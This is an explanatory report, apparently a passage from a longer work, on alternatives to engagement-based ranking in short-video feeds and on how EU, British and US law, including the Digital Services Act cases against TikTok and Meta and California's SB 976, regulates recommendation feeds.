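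### Favouring what opposed groups both approve

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes several ways to calculate it. In one simple version, an item's score is its approval rate in whichever group likes it least. Suppose 90% of the left and 20% of the right approve of one clip, while 50% and 45% approve of another. If the groups are equal in size, the divisive first clip has the higher average approval (55% compared with 47.5%), but the second has the higher bridging score (45% compared with 20%).

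The best-known working example is Community Notes, in which X's users write and rate notes that add context to posts. In outline, its model predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model learns the viewpoints, which are numbers, from the ratings. If only one side praises a note, the viewpoint term can explain the praise, and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. If both sides praise it, a shared viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the estimate rises. X shows a note publicly only when this estimate is high enough. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that an ordinary recommender does the reverse, using the viewpoint term to give people items close to their own position.

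The designers also decide how many numbers describe a viewpoint, which determines how many kinds of disagreement the system can detect. With a single number for left and right, it can't detect that a video both parties like divides the old from the young. Bridging also offers little protection to a small group that both large groups dislike. A clip mocking Roma people could win approval from left and right alike and score highly.

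There is still little evidence that bridging improves feeds. One of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested replaced posts about politics or social issues with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The ranker did not detectably reduce hostility, and users spent less time on X. The predictions may have been wrong, since the researchers did not use approval from real Republicans and Democrats.

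### Changing what training rewards

All the methods described so far can adjust the order of videos after a model has made its predictions. Engineers can instead change the reward, so that the model learns to propose different videos. Kuaishou did this by shrinking the reward for videos from the content farms described earlier.

Suppose the engineers halve the reward for farm videos, and the average reward in a batch is 0.3. A farm video's reward of 0.4 becomes 0.2, which is below the average, so training makes the model less likely to suggest the video instead of more likely. All farm videos' rewards shrink by the same factor, so the model can still tell better ones from worse.

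Halving the reward suits content farms, where the company wants fewer videos rather than none. A farm video with a reward of 0.8 still counts as 0.4, which is above the average, so training continues to encourage the most gripping ones. This would suit extreme content less well. For clips that glorify self-harm, engineers would need to cut the reward to zero or close to it, or subtract a penalty large enough to outweigh any engagement.

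Wider social aims are harder to reward because they can't be measured for each video. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, people's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but researchers can't tell from a survey taken months later which of several thousand posts caused the rise. A company could use such surveys to choose between complete rankers after long trials. To train a model, it would still need a proxy it can calculate for each clip, and optimising for that proxy would risk the same distortions as optimising for watch time.

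### Letting viewers choose the ranker

Viewers could also set the priorities themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 qualities, such as wisdom and usefulness. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues measured on X, and has a language model score how strongly each post expresses them. A post scores zero for a value if it contradicts that value or simply doesn't express it, so if a viewer asked for more posts about caring, this score alone would treat a cruel post the same as a weather report.

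Choosing a ranker in advance takes more thought than lingering on a clip, so it is better evidence of what someone wants on reflection. Letting people choose also avoids imposing one set of values on everybody. But most people may keep the default. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found that Youth Mode on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai effectively blocks potentially harmful videos, but few teenagers turn it on.

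A ranker chosen by the viewer can usually reorder only the videos that the platform supplies. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took hostile ones from other participants' feeds. Their browser extension worked only on the website, whereas people mostly watch short videos in phone apps. To give app users a choice of ranker, TikTok or YouTube would have to open its app to outside rankers or offer alternatives itself. Viewers could still deliberately ask for more contemptuous videos.

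### Whose reading of a video counts

People who agree on which values matter may still disagree about which ones a post expresses. *Whose Values?* (2025) collected 32,370 judgments from 1,079 people about the values in 5,211 social media posts. Agreement was low, both among the people and between people and language models. Averaging the answers would hide this disagreement and favour the most common reading. The paper proposes personalised measurement instead. This suits viewers choosing what to see, but it would be a poor way to identify hate, because people who share a prejudice may not recognise it.

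*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows mathematically that a small group's tastes can be harder for a recommender to learn when they differ from the mainstream, and that the recommender may then suppress the content the group prefers. A penalty based on average opinion could add to this suppression by demoting videos that a minority values but most people find strange.

It seems reasonable to give viewers the most say over videos that waste their own time, and less over videos that threaten or degrade somebody else. The people targeted by those videos know relevant things that an audience survey leaves out. But they shouldn't have an automatic veto, since politicians and companies also treat fair criticism as an attack.

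### Errors across languages and dialects

Harm classifiers are more accurate on some videos than others, and a ranking penalty based on their output can reduce the views of harmless videos they misclassify. Suppose a classifier gives the harmless tap tutorial a harm probability of 0.2 because it errs on the speaker's dialect. The table shows how the penalty weight affects the scores.

| Penalty weight | Enraging clip | Tutorial, read correctly | Tutorial, dialect misread |
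|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 14 | −0.1 | 2.7 | −0.1 |

At a weight of 5, the correctly classified tutorial outscores the enraging clip, but the misclassified one scores almost a point below it. The misclassified tutorial only draws level at a weight of 14, when both videos have fallen below almost everything else. Raising the weight doesn't correct the classifier's errors, and each increase further lowers the scores of videos by speakers it misclassifies.

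Classifiers can also fail on material unlike their training data. Lu and colleagues tested Google's Perspective tool, which many researchers use to detect toxic text, on Kuaishou's videos. At best it classified 61.9% of them correctly, while labelling every video acceptable would have been right 57.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the tool's age and its inability to process images. Saffari and Pierri found that even models that process images struggle to match native speakers' judgments. A platform that wants to penalise harm fairly needs labelled examples and reviewers in each language, and these cost the most per viewer in languages with few speakers.

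### Gaming the new target

Creators already tailor their videos to watch time, and they will do the same with any measure that replaces it. Yang and colleagues had to train ByteDance's system on visual tricks that uploaders use to evade moderation, such as split screens. Creators can also use coded words to hide contempt from a classifier that relies on transcripts. If reports or dislikes lower a video's score, an organised group can use them against a creator it wants to silence. Kuaishou limits such abuse by having human reviewers check disputed cases before adding them to KuaiMod's training data, but this adds cost and delay.

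Bridging is vulnerable to people who pretend to belong to the other side. Some members of a group could rate ordinary posts as their opponents do until the system classes them as opponents. If the whole group then approved its own propaganda, the system would count that as approval from both sides.

Some adaptation by creators would help. Stray and colleagues changed what participants saw but not what creators earned. They expect a larger effect if a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, because politicians, journalists and other prominent creators might then write more of them. They couldn't test this with a browser extension, but a platform could change the ranking for everyone in some regions for several months and compare what creators post there with what creators post elsewhere.

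## What do European Union and British law require of recommendation feeds?

European Union law requires the largest platforms to look for harm that their ranking causes and take steps to reduce it. British law is more specific, and lists kinds of content that platforms must keep out of children's feeds or show to children less often.

### A law about the system

The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has applied in full since February 2024. It leaves other laws to define illegal content, and it doesn't oblige platforms to monitor everything that users upload. Much of it concerns how a platform works, including how it handles complaints, shows advertisements and orders a feed. The heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces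 those duties, while national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators oversee smaller platforms, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*

The EU's Digital Services Act can address harm that comes from repetition. No moderator would remove a single "what I eat in a day" clip, but under the Act a regulator can ask why the system showed 200 of them to the same girl.

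Article 27 requires every platform with a recommender system, except those run by small firms, to explain in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in choosing what people see, and why some count for more than others. It doesn't require them to publish the weights. The company in the earlier example could write that comments count for more than likes because they show stronger interest. It wouldn't have to reveal that a comment was worth two likes, or a second of watching a hundredth of a like. Without those figures, nobody outside the company could work out that the enraging clip would rank higher.

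Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each feed that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other traits. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it said the feed would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world. A viewer drawn to self-harm clips would probably see far fewer of them in that feed, since most people swipe past them. But platforms can keep the personalised feed as the default, so the option helps only those who know about it and switch. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a non-profiled feed, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept reverting to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal.

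### Assessing and reducing systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 matter most for extreme content. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect, the largest platforms must assess the systemic risks that their services create. A systemic risk is a society-wide harm, and the law lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression and the rights of the child
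- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence

Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each of these risks. The last three groups cover effects that are "actual or foreseeable", so a company can't wait for proof that its feed has made people ill before it assesses that risk.

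Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures tailored to the risks the company has found, such as testing and adapting the recommender. Companies must also consider how a measure affects fundamental rights. Demoting all political videos, for example, might reduce hostility but interfere with those rights. The law does not specify the right balance or limit how many sad videos a feed may show. Each company proposes its own measures, and the Commission can challenge them.

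In 2024, the Commission applied the duty to assess features before launch to TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos. It opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before releasing the app. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently, but kept the feed that the app is built around. The Commission made the promise binding less than four months after opening the case.

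Article 28 of the DSA separately requires platforms, except those run by the smallest firms, to provide minors with a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to do this. They aren't binding, but they cover ranking in more detail than the DSA itself. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes them as the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit ones, such as chosen preferences and survey answers. The guidelines recommend that a young person's feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed.

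### Audits, data and fines

Each of the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them. It must also publish its risk assessment and the audit report, though it may leave out confidential information. The company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Auditors also have no agreed standard for how much repetition is too much, though they can still confirm that a company assessed the risk.

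Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets outside researchers seek access to platforms' internal data. A national regulator vets the researchers and their project, which must concern systemic risks, and then requests the data from the platform. Detailed rules have applied since October 2025. Researchers could in principle obtain the sequences of videos that real people saw and the scores that determined their order. This would overcome the main weakness of test accounts, which is that researchers have to invent their behaviour. However, platforms can ask a regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, which could easily include ranking weights.

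The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion.

Actual fines can be far smaller. In December 2025, the Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, on X. It concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not how X ranks posts.

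### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. In a preliminary finding, the Commission formally states which breaches it believes it has found. TikTok can then examine the files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can issue a non-compliance decision only after these steps, and the decision may carry a fine that reflects the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, as IT-Online explains.

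In its findings of 6 February on addictive design, the Commission argued that TikTok can put users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up. It suggested disabling infinite scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks, and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

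*EU charges TikTok with failing to protect children's privacy under the DSA* (2026) reports that on 24 July the Commission found that users aged 13 to 15 could easily switch their accounts from private to public, and that anyone online could see the accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds, even without a TikTok login. These findings concern contact from strangers rather than ranking.

In their findings of 6 November, which concern ranking itself, EU regulators allege that TikTok did not properly assess the risk that its For You feed would draw people into rabbit holes about sadness, isolation or body image, and that it did not take adequate measures against it. Martin reported that officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that the officials knew of no earlier case anywhere. One official said that the investigation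 was "addressing a business model". The officials want TikTok to choose videos by users' stated preferences instead of inferring their wishes from watch time and similar behaviour.

TikTok has rejected these findings too. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that TikTok told the legal news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission had already found that two controls, refreshing the feed and pressing "Not interested", have only a temporary effect. TikTok has logs that could settle this, and it could publish how often people see a subject in the weeks after they reject it.

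### How strong is the case?

The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. A typical user would watch that many videos in roughly 69 days. The sample is weaker evidence if it came from only a few feeds, because clips within one feed tend to be alike. The Commission sensibly keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this means outsiders can't yet check the work.

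Independent tests with artificial accounts have repeatedly found that TikTok shows more of whatever an account lingers on, including videos about mental health, so that part of the allegation is well supported. There is much less evidence that such a feed makes people ill. The Commission may not need to prove that it does, because the law requires TikTok to assess and reduce foreseeable risks. TikTok could therefore have broken Article 34 by failing to investigate a plausible danger properly, even if the danger later turned out to be small.

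TikTok's best legal argument may be that nobody told it how much repetition the law allows. Dittmer, who writes for Amnesty International, also criticises the lack of clarity, but she argues that it puts regulators at a disadvantage, because under the DSA they have to prove a breach without first having set sufficiently clear standards. She wants binding design standards that companies must show they meet.

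The proposed remedy suits harm to the viewer's own mental health, which is the subject of the Commission's case. A woman recovering from anorexia could tell the app to stop showing her diet videos, and it would stop if the system gave her request more weight than the time she spent paused on them. Like ranking by survey answers, the remedy would do little about content that harms other people.

The findings against TikTok are not final. In a round-up on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described TikTok as "preliminarily found in breach". The Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings against X to a fine. At that pace, it would decide on the rabbit-hole findings in the spring of 2028, and TikTok could then appeal to the EU's courts.

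### TikTok's risk assessment

TikTok's risk assessment for 2025 is probably the most useful public evidence in the case. In it, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeatedly viewing permitted videos can harm their well-being. The dispute is therefore about how TikTok responded to these risks. Isola, a legal researcher, compared the document with Articles 34 and 35 and found gaps at each stage.

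In its risk assessment, TikTok puts "Concentrated Content" (series of similar videos) into a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It gives the whole category one set of ratings, with severity medium-high and harm likely, and concludes that its safeguards reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium. A reader can't tell how much of the risk comes from the recommender and how much from, say, teenagers copying a dangerous stunt. Isola also found little about what users see after a first video on a sensitive theme, including how often similar videos follow and whether they become more extreme.

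TikTok's main safeguard against such series is its dispersion models, but the company doesn't state how much repetition they allow. It says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". TikTok could truthfully describe very different limits as dispersion. For someone who watches 290 videos a day, a rule that only prevented two dieting videos from appearing in a row could allow 145 of them, while a limit of one in 50 would allow about six.

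TikTok says its safeguards work, citing the number of videos it has removed under its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But those figures aren't evidence of whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that break no rule.

The assessment also covers tools that let users change their feeds. TikTok measures these tools by counting the people who use them, and one of its counts is about 2.6 million EU users in March 2025. Such a count doesn't show whether the feeds changed. A rising count could even be a bad sign, because people who keep seeing videos they don't want have more reason to use the tools.

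TikTok could test its safeguards directly. For everyone who finishes a video on a sensitive theme, it could count how many of their next 100 videos are on that theme, then publish the average and the figure for the most exposed 1%. Washington Post reporters calculated something similar from donated viewing histories, with far less data than TikTok has. TikTok could then switch dispersion off for a small random group of adults and compare them with adults who still have it. Withholding a safeguard would be ethically awkward, but TikTok could instead compare the current models with stricter ones.

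### The parallel case against Meta

Meta faces similar allegations about Instagram and Facebook, both of which carry Reels. In April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed and reduced the risk of children under 13 using the two services. On 10 July it added preliminary findings on addictive design (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It objected to the same features as on TikTok, including the personalised recommender. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented".

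That last phrase would be hard to enforce. Meta already adds predicted survey answers to its ranking score, so it could say that it has complied. To judge whether a feed had become less engagement-oriented, a regulator would need to know the weights in the ranking score or measure how the feed changed. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the findings contestable and says they are easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. A court may eventually have to decide how far a duty to reduce risk lets the Commission redesign a product.

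Officials acknowledged in November that other platforms also push people into rabbit holes and said they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok". They did not name any others.

### New EU laws on the way

Two planned laws would replace some of this argument about risk with direct rules. The Commission proposed the first, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. It would set age limits for opening accounts and make parts of the guidelines on minors binding. It would treat endless feeds without meaningful breaks, among other designs, as encouraging compulsive use. The protections would apply by default unless the platform had established that the user was over 18, so they would also cover adults who hadn't shown their age.

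The most important provision for ranking would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired it. Its effect depends heavily on the word "solely". In the worked example, the enraging clip beat the tutorial by 1.4 points. If a 15-year-old had told the app she wanted repair videos, and the company had given the tutorial an extra 0.1 points for that, the ranking would no longer rely solely on engagement, but the enraging clip would still come first. Members of the European Parliament call for stricter rules in the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, including a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and on recommendations to minors based on profiling.

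The KIDS Act would also speed up enforcement. The largest companies would have to submit compliance plans to the Commission and an outside auditor, and the Commission says it would finish investigations of suspected breaches within 90 days (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). In the main TikTok case, the Commission took nearly two years to issue preliminary findings on addictive design. The Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal and may change it.

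The second planned law, the Digital Fairness Act, is a consumer protection law. It would cover traders in general, including apps too small for the DSA's heaviest duties, and would protect adults as well as children. Its targets include manipulative design and personalisation that pushes people in unhealthy directions, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Isola expects that it may require companies to give people accessible and effective controls to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. With autoplay off, viewers would have to choose to start each clip, so watching would be somewhat better evidence of what they want. But if these features stay on by default, the controls would have the same weakness as the non-profiled feed, since most people may never use them.

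A public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act closed in October 2025. According to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then announced that the proposal would come in the last quarter of 2026. Dittmer still described it as a forthcoming law in mid-November, so platforms have no duties under it yet.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

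Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 bases its duties on kinds of content rather than on systemic risk. Platforms that children are likely to use must assess how likely children are to encounter each kind of harmful content, taking the platform's algorithms into account, and protect them from it. The communications regulator, Ofcom, has explained how to meet these duties in codes of practice for children's safety, which took effect on 25 July 2025. A company that follows the codes is treated as having complied. It may use other methods, but must show that they meet the law's requirements.

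The codes contain specific instructions for recommender systems on services where the risk of harmful content is medium or high.

| Category in the Act | Examples | What should happen in a child's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography; material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | The system leaves it out |
| Priority content | Hatred, bullying, serious violence, dangerous stunts | The system makes it much less prominent |

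Ofcom identifies two kinds of harmful content that the Act doesn't list: material that promotes depression and hopelessness, and material that stigmatises body types. Large platforms should also let children give negative feedback on recommendations.

The feed rules apply to videos that are likely to be harmful, even before a moderator has decided whether they are. A platform can therefore act on a classifier's estimate or a handful of reports. This will affect some harmless videos, but each mistake does less harm than a removal would, since the video stays up and can still appear in adults' feeds.

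Engineers can follow these instructions more easily than a duty to reduce systemic risk, and regulators can check them by looking at what appears on a child's account. The British rules are stronger where a single video is dangerous, but a feed could show a 14-year-old dozens of ordinary dieting clips without breaking the specific rules for recommenders, as long as none of the clips encouraged an eating disorder. The Commission's case against TikTok targets feeds like this.

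The feed rules also depend on knowing which users are children. A 13-year-old whom the app mistakes for an adult gets the adult feed, so under the codes, risky services should use highly effective age checks. For adults, the Act requires platforms to tackle illegal content, but it leaves legal videos that are hateful or promote conspiracy theories largely to each company's own rules and to optional filters on the biggest services.

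Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to restrict access to a service in Britain. It issued its first fines in 2025, to the message board 4chan, the operator of an app that makes fake nude images, and a pornography company. None of these fines concerned a recommendation feed. Ofcom can easily prove that an age check is missing, but it would have to test many accounts to show that a feed makes violent videos too prominent.

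Data protection law offers another way to regulate feeds. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, began investigating how TikTok uses the personal data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend content to them. In such a case the regulator has to decide whether the company may use a teenager's viewing history in this way at all, which doesn't require classifying any videos.

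British policy has since moved towards design features and age limits. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms keep videos that may be illegal out of everyone's recommendations until someone has reviewed them. In January 2026 the government announced a consultation on children's use of social media, including possible limits on infinite scrolling. It has also announced a ban on social media for under-16s (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). If the ban works, the children's feed rules will mainly protect 16- and 17-year-olds on those services. Younger children who get round the ban by posing as adults would lose that protection.

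## How do the United States, China and Australia restrict feeds?

In the United States, companies can challenge almost any rule about feeds as a restriction on speech, so judges largely decide what states may do. Chinese law specifies which values companies' algorithms must promote. Australia has so far not regulated how platforms rank videos, but it bars children under 16 from holding accounts.

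### Two protections for American platforms

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The section also protects services that remove material in good faith. Its exceptions include federal crimes and copyright.

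Congress wrote Section 230 before recommendation feeds existed, so courts have had to decide whether recommending someone else's video to a particular user counts as publishing it. Federal appeals courts in New York (2019) and Virginia (2025) held in cases about Facebook that it does. The Supreme Court heard a similar case about YouTube in 2023 but decided it without answering the question.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech, including the choice and arrangement of other people's words. For example, a state can't make a newspaper print a politician's reply. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it applies its own content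 standards to a feed such as Facebook's.

In a footnote, the justices left open how to treat feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore independent content standards. TikTok's feed is hard to classify because the company applies its own standards to decide which videos are eligible, then ranks those largely by predicted user behaviour.

### *Anderson v. TikTok*

Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died in December 2021 after copying a "blackout challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued TikTok, alleging that its For You feed had recommended the video to Nylah. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but a federal appeals court in Philadelphia revived much of it in August 2024.

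The judges reasoned that, under *Moody*, a platform that compiles other people's posts in its own way is engaged in its own expression. Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provides, so they concluded that it doesn't protect TikTok's recommendations. They suggested that the answer might differ if Nylah had found the video by searching. *Moody* left open how to treat algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, but the judges noted that TikTok's algorithm allegedly also used facts such as age, so the case didn't raise that question. They did not decide whether TikTok was to blame for Nylah's death.

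The second step is open to doubt. A feed can express the platform's choices and still consist of other people's content, just as a newspaper's letters page expresses the editor's choices but consists of other people's writing. Congress can also protect expressive activity from lawsuits. *Moody* was about the Constitution, so it doesn't settle the meaning of Section 230, a statute from 1996. And if every selection counts as the platform's own speech, Section 230 protects very little, since a service has to put posts in some order.

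The ruling nevertheless creates a problem for the companies, because insisting that a feed is their own speech weakens their claim that they only carry other people's. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that a California ruling has called into question whether companies that lose Section 230 protection in this way would at least gain First Amendment protection.

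### California's law on "addictive feeds"

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, stops platforms from giving a personalised feed to anyone they know to be a minor unless a parent has verifiably consented. It calls these feeds "addictive", but its definition depends on what data they use, not on their effects. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, a ruling by the federal judge hearing the companies' challenges, sets out the definition and its exceptions. They work roughly like this:

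| Why the app shows a clip to a child | Allowed without a parent's consent? |
|---|---|
| The child's viewing history suggests she will watch it | No |
| She asked for that creator's videos | Yes |
| It matches her search | Yes |
| It is popular with everybody | Yes |
| It comes next in a creator's series and doesn't start automatically | Yes |

Platforms must also let parents limit a child's time on personalised feeds, with a default limit of one hour a day. From January 2027, they will have to assess whether users are minors instead of acting only when they already know.

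Like the EU's non-profiled feeds, a feed of popular clips would not target the few viewers who linger on self-harm videos, but it could still favour videos that enrage most people.

The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law in 2024. Davila blocked some provisions, including limits on night-time notifications, but not the rules on personalised feeds. The appeals court mostly upheld that decision in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). Because NetChoice had challenged the law as a whole, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The appeals judges said that feeds range from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' revealed preferences. Placing a feed in that range requires facts about each company's algorithm, so Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately.

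On 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block the feed rules for any of them. TikTok had argued that it uses its feed to tell viewers that the content is consistent with its values and that they will probably find it informative or entertaining. Davila answered that the company doesn't supply the important part of this message, because a predictive model determines what is interesting. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the viewer will find them interesting, not because its directors think cats are good. But when it bans hate speech, people have judged that hate speech is bad, and the First Amendment protects that judgment.

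The companies replied that people do make choices about ranking, such as setting engagement as the goal. Davila held that this choice conveys no message either.

He describes the training accurately, since nothing in an engagement score marks a clip as good or bad, but his comparison to a mirror is less accurate. In the earlier worked example, changing the weights on likes and comments put a different clip first for the same viewer, even though the predictions about her stayed the same. The feed therefore reflects the company's priorities as well as her interests. That supports the companies' claim that people shape the ranking, although deciding that a comment is worth two likes is still very different from telling viewers something.

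The Constitution protects a tabloid editor who prints whatever sells, even if she has no opinion about the stories, which makes her a harder case for the ruling. Davila's reasoning implies that she differs from the algorithm because she still picks each story herself. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) considers the decision a blow both to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

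Davila also draws a sharper line between moderation and personalisation than engineers can. A platform can combine the two in one score, adding predicted watch time and subtracting a penalty for hateful content. SB 976 allows that penalty because it requires no data about the viewer. But the law would apparently stop TikTok from predicting which videos a particular child would object to, unless a parent agreed, because TikTok's model relies on the child's past behaviour.

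### The viewer's right to see things

Young people have free-speech rights too, including a right to receive information. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed on this point with two other organisations. Davila had rejected a similar argument from the companies, reasoning that minors can still search for anything on the platform.

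Search is only a partial substitute, because people can't look for something they have never heard of. Amy Russell, who first learned from TikTok that she might have ADHD, would have had little reason to search for it. However, the law lets a parent switch personalisation back on, and a feed ranked by popularity would still show teenagers many subjects they hadn't searched for.

In June, California's lawyers told the court about a girl who had passed out after her feed showed her a blackout-challenge clip (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Judge Davila later refused to suspend the rules while Meta, Google and TikTok appealed, finding that the companies had not shown irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). California filed its arguments with the appeals court in October (MediaPost, *California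 To Court*, 2026). Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further facts could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

### New York and California's second law

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, takes a similar approach. The state's attorney general issued the final rules on age checks and parental consent in July, and they take effect on 25 January 2027 (Hughes, 2026, *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds*). A platform will have to establish that a user is an adult or get a parent's consent before supplying a personalised feed. Search results and feeds of followed accounts can fall outside the restriction. Platforms will need separate permission to send notifications about personalised feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.

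On 23 November 2026, NetChoice sued to block New York's rules on social media feeds (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026). It argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that adults will have to give up some privacy to keep their feeds. The rules require platforms to offer a way to prove age without a government ID and to limit how they use the information. Even so, an adult who refuses every check would lose the personalised feed, so the law burdens people it wasn't meant to protect.

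California has meanwhile gone further with a new law, AB 1709. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that lobbied for the change, the bill began as a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, but legislators turned it into a ban on offering them addictive design features. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as part of a package of laws (Law360, *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*). Meta, Google and TikTok sued on 4 November. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* says their claims mostly repeat those Davila rejected in August, though EPIC had filed a brief supporting the state in that case.

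Judges elsewhere may rule differently on these laws, since Davila's ruling doesn't bind courts in New York. In June 2026, Ohio won an appeal over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick, who covers such cases for the technology blog Techdirt, criticises the appeals court for relying on selected horror stories about children and ignoring evidence of a more complicated picture.

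### Suing over the design

Families, school districts and states have also sued the companies for harm already done. Section 230 is an obstacle to claims that blame particular videos, so lawyers blame the product itself, including its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and weak age checks. The companies designed these features, which work the same way whatever the videos show.

This strategy has allowed cases to proceed, but it limits what they can establish about extreme content. The more a plaintiff relies on what the clips contained, the stronger the Section 230 defence becomes. A verdict that an app is addictive doesn't show that its ranking favours hateful or violent material.

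A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was $6 million, and the trial judge has refused to overturn it, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The sum is small for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims are pending.

New Mexico won far more. A jury there returned a $375 million verdict, finding that Meta had hidden the full extent of the mental health harm its apps caused (Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like pollution, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He also required changes that include monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions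 on notifications (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

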